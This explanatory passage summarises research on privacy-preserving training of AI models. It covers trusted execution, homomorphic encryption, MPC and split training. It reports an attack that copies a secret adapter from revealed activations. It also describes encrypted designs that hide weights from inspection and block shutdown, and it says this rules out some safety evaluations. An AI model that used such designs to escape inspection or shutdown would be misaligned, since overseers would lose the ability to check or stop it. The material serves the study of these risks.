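In a trusted execution environment (TEE), reviewed tools can examine the weights and release short answers, whereas under homomorphic encryption only the key holder can read the weights or anything computed from them. Mihara's test software decrypts checkpoints and measures their accuracy, but he warns that a real service must never pass such results to the server. An engineer who is given the key in order to debug the run can also decrypt the model.

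Under MPC, the parties can agree to reveal selected values, but Xie and colleagues show that this can be dangerous. Some earlier systems revealed a model's internal activations to the owner of the training data. From one batch of 32 examples, that owner could build a copy of the secret adapter that gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs. However, a model that the data owner trained alone already agreed with the original on up to 92% of inputs in the easier tasks. The adapter is also tiny, and nobody could recover a trillion weights from 32 examples. A model owner would still have to check every diagnostic value for leaks of this kind.

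In Xie and colleagues' own system, the arithmetic occasionally fails and corrupts a whole training step. This happened in about 10% of steps on one task and half of them on another. The software detects and discards these steps without either party learning which they were. Accuracy remained close to that of ordinary training, but because nobody can see the faults, engineers could not have investigated one that the designers had not foreseen.

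Split training lets participants observe more of the process. They can follow the loss, and engineers could still notice a spike because orthogonal changes preserve the gradient norm. Individual weights and activations are harder to follow because their values change meaning with every new matrix. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety evaluations and could help someone run a harmful service that nobody can shut down. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behavior together and publish the results.
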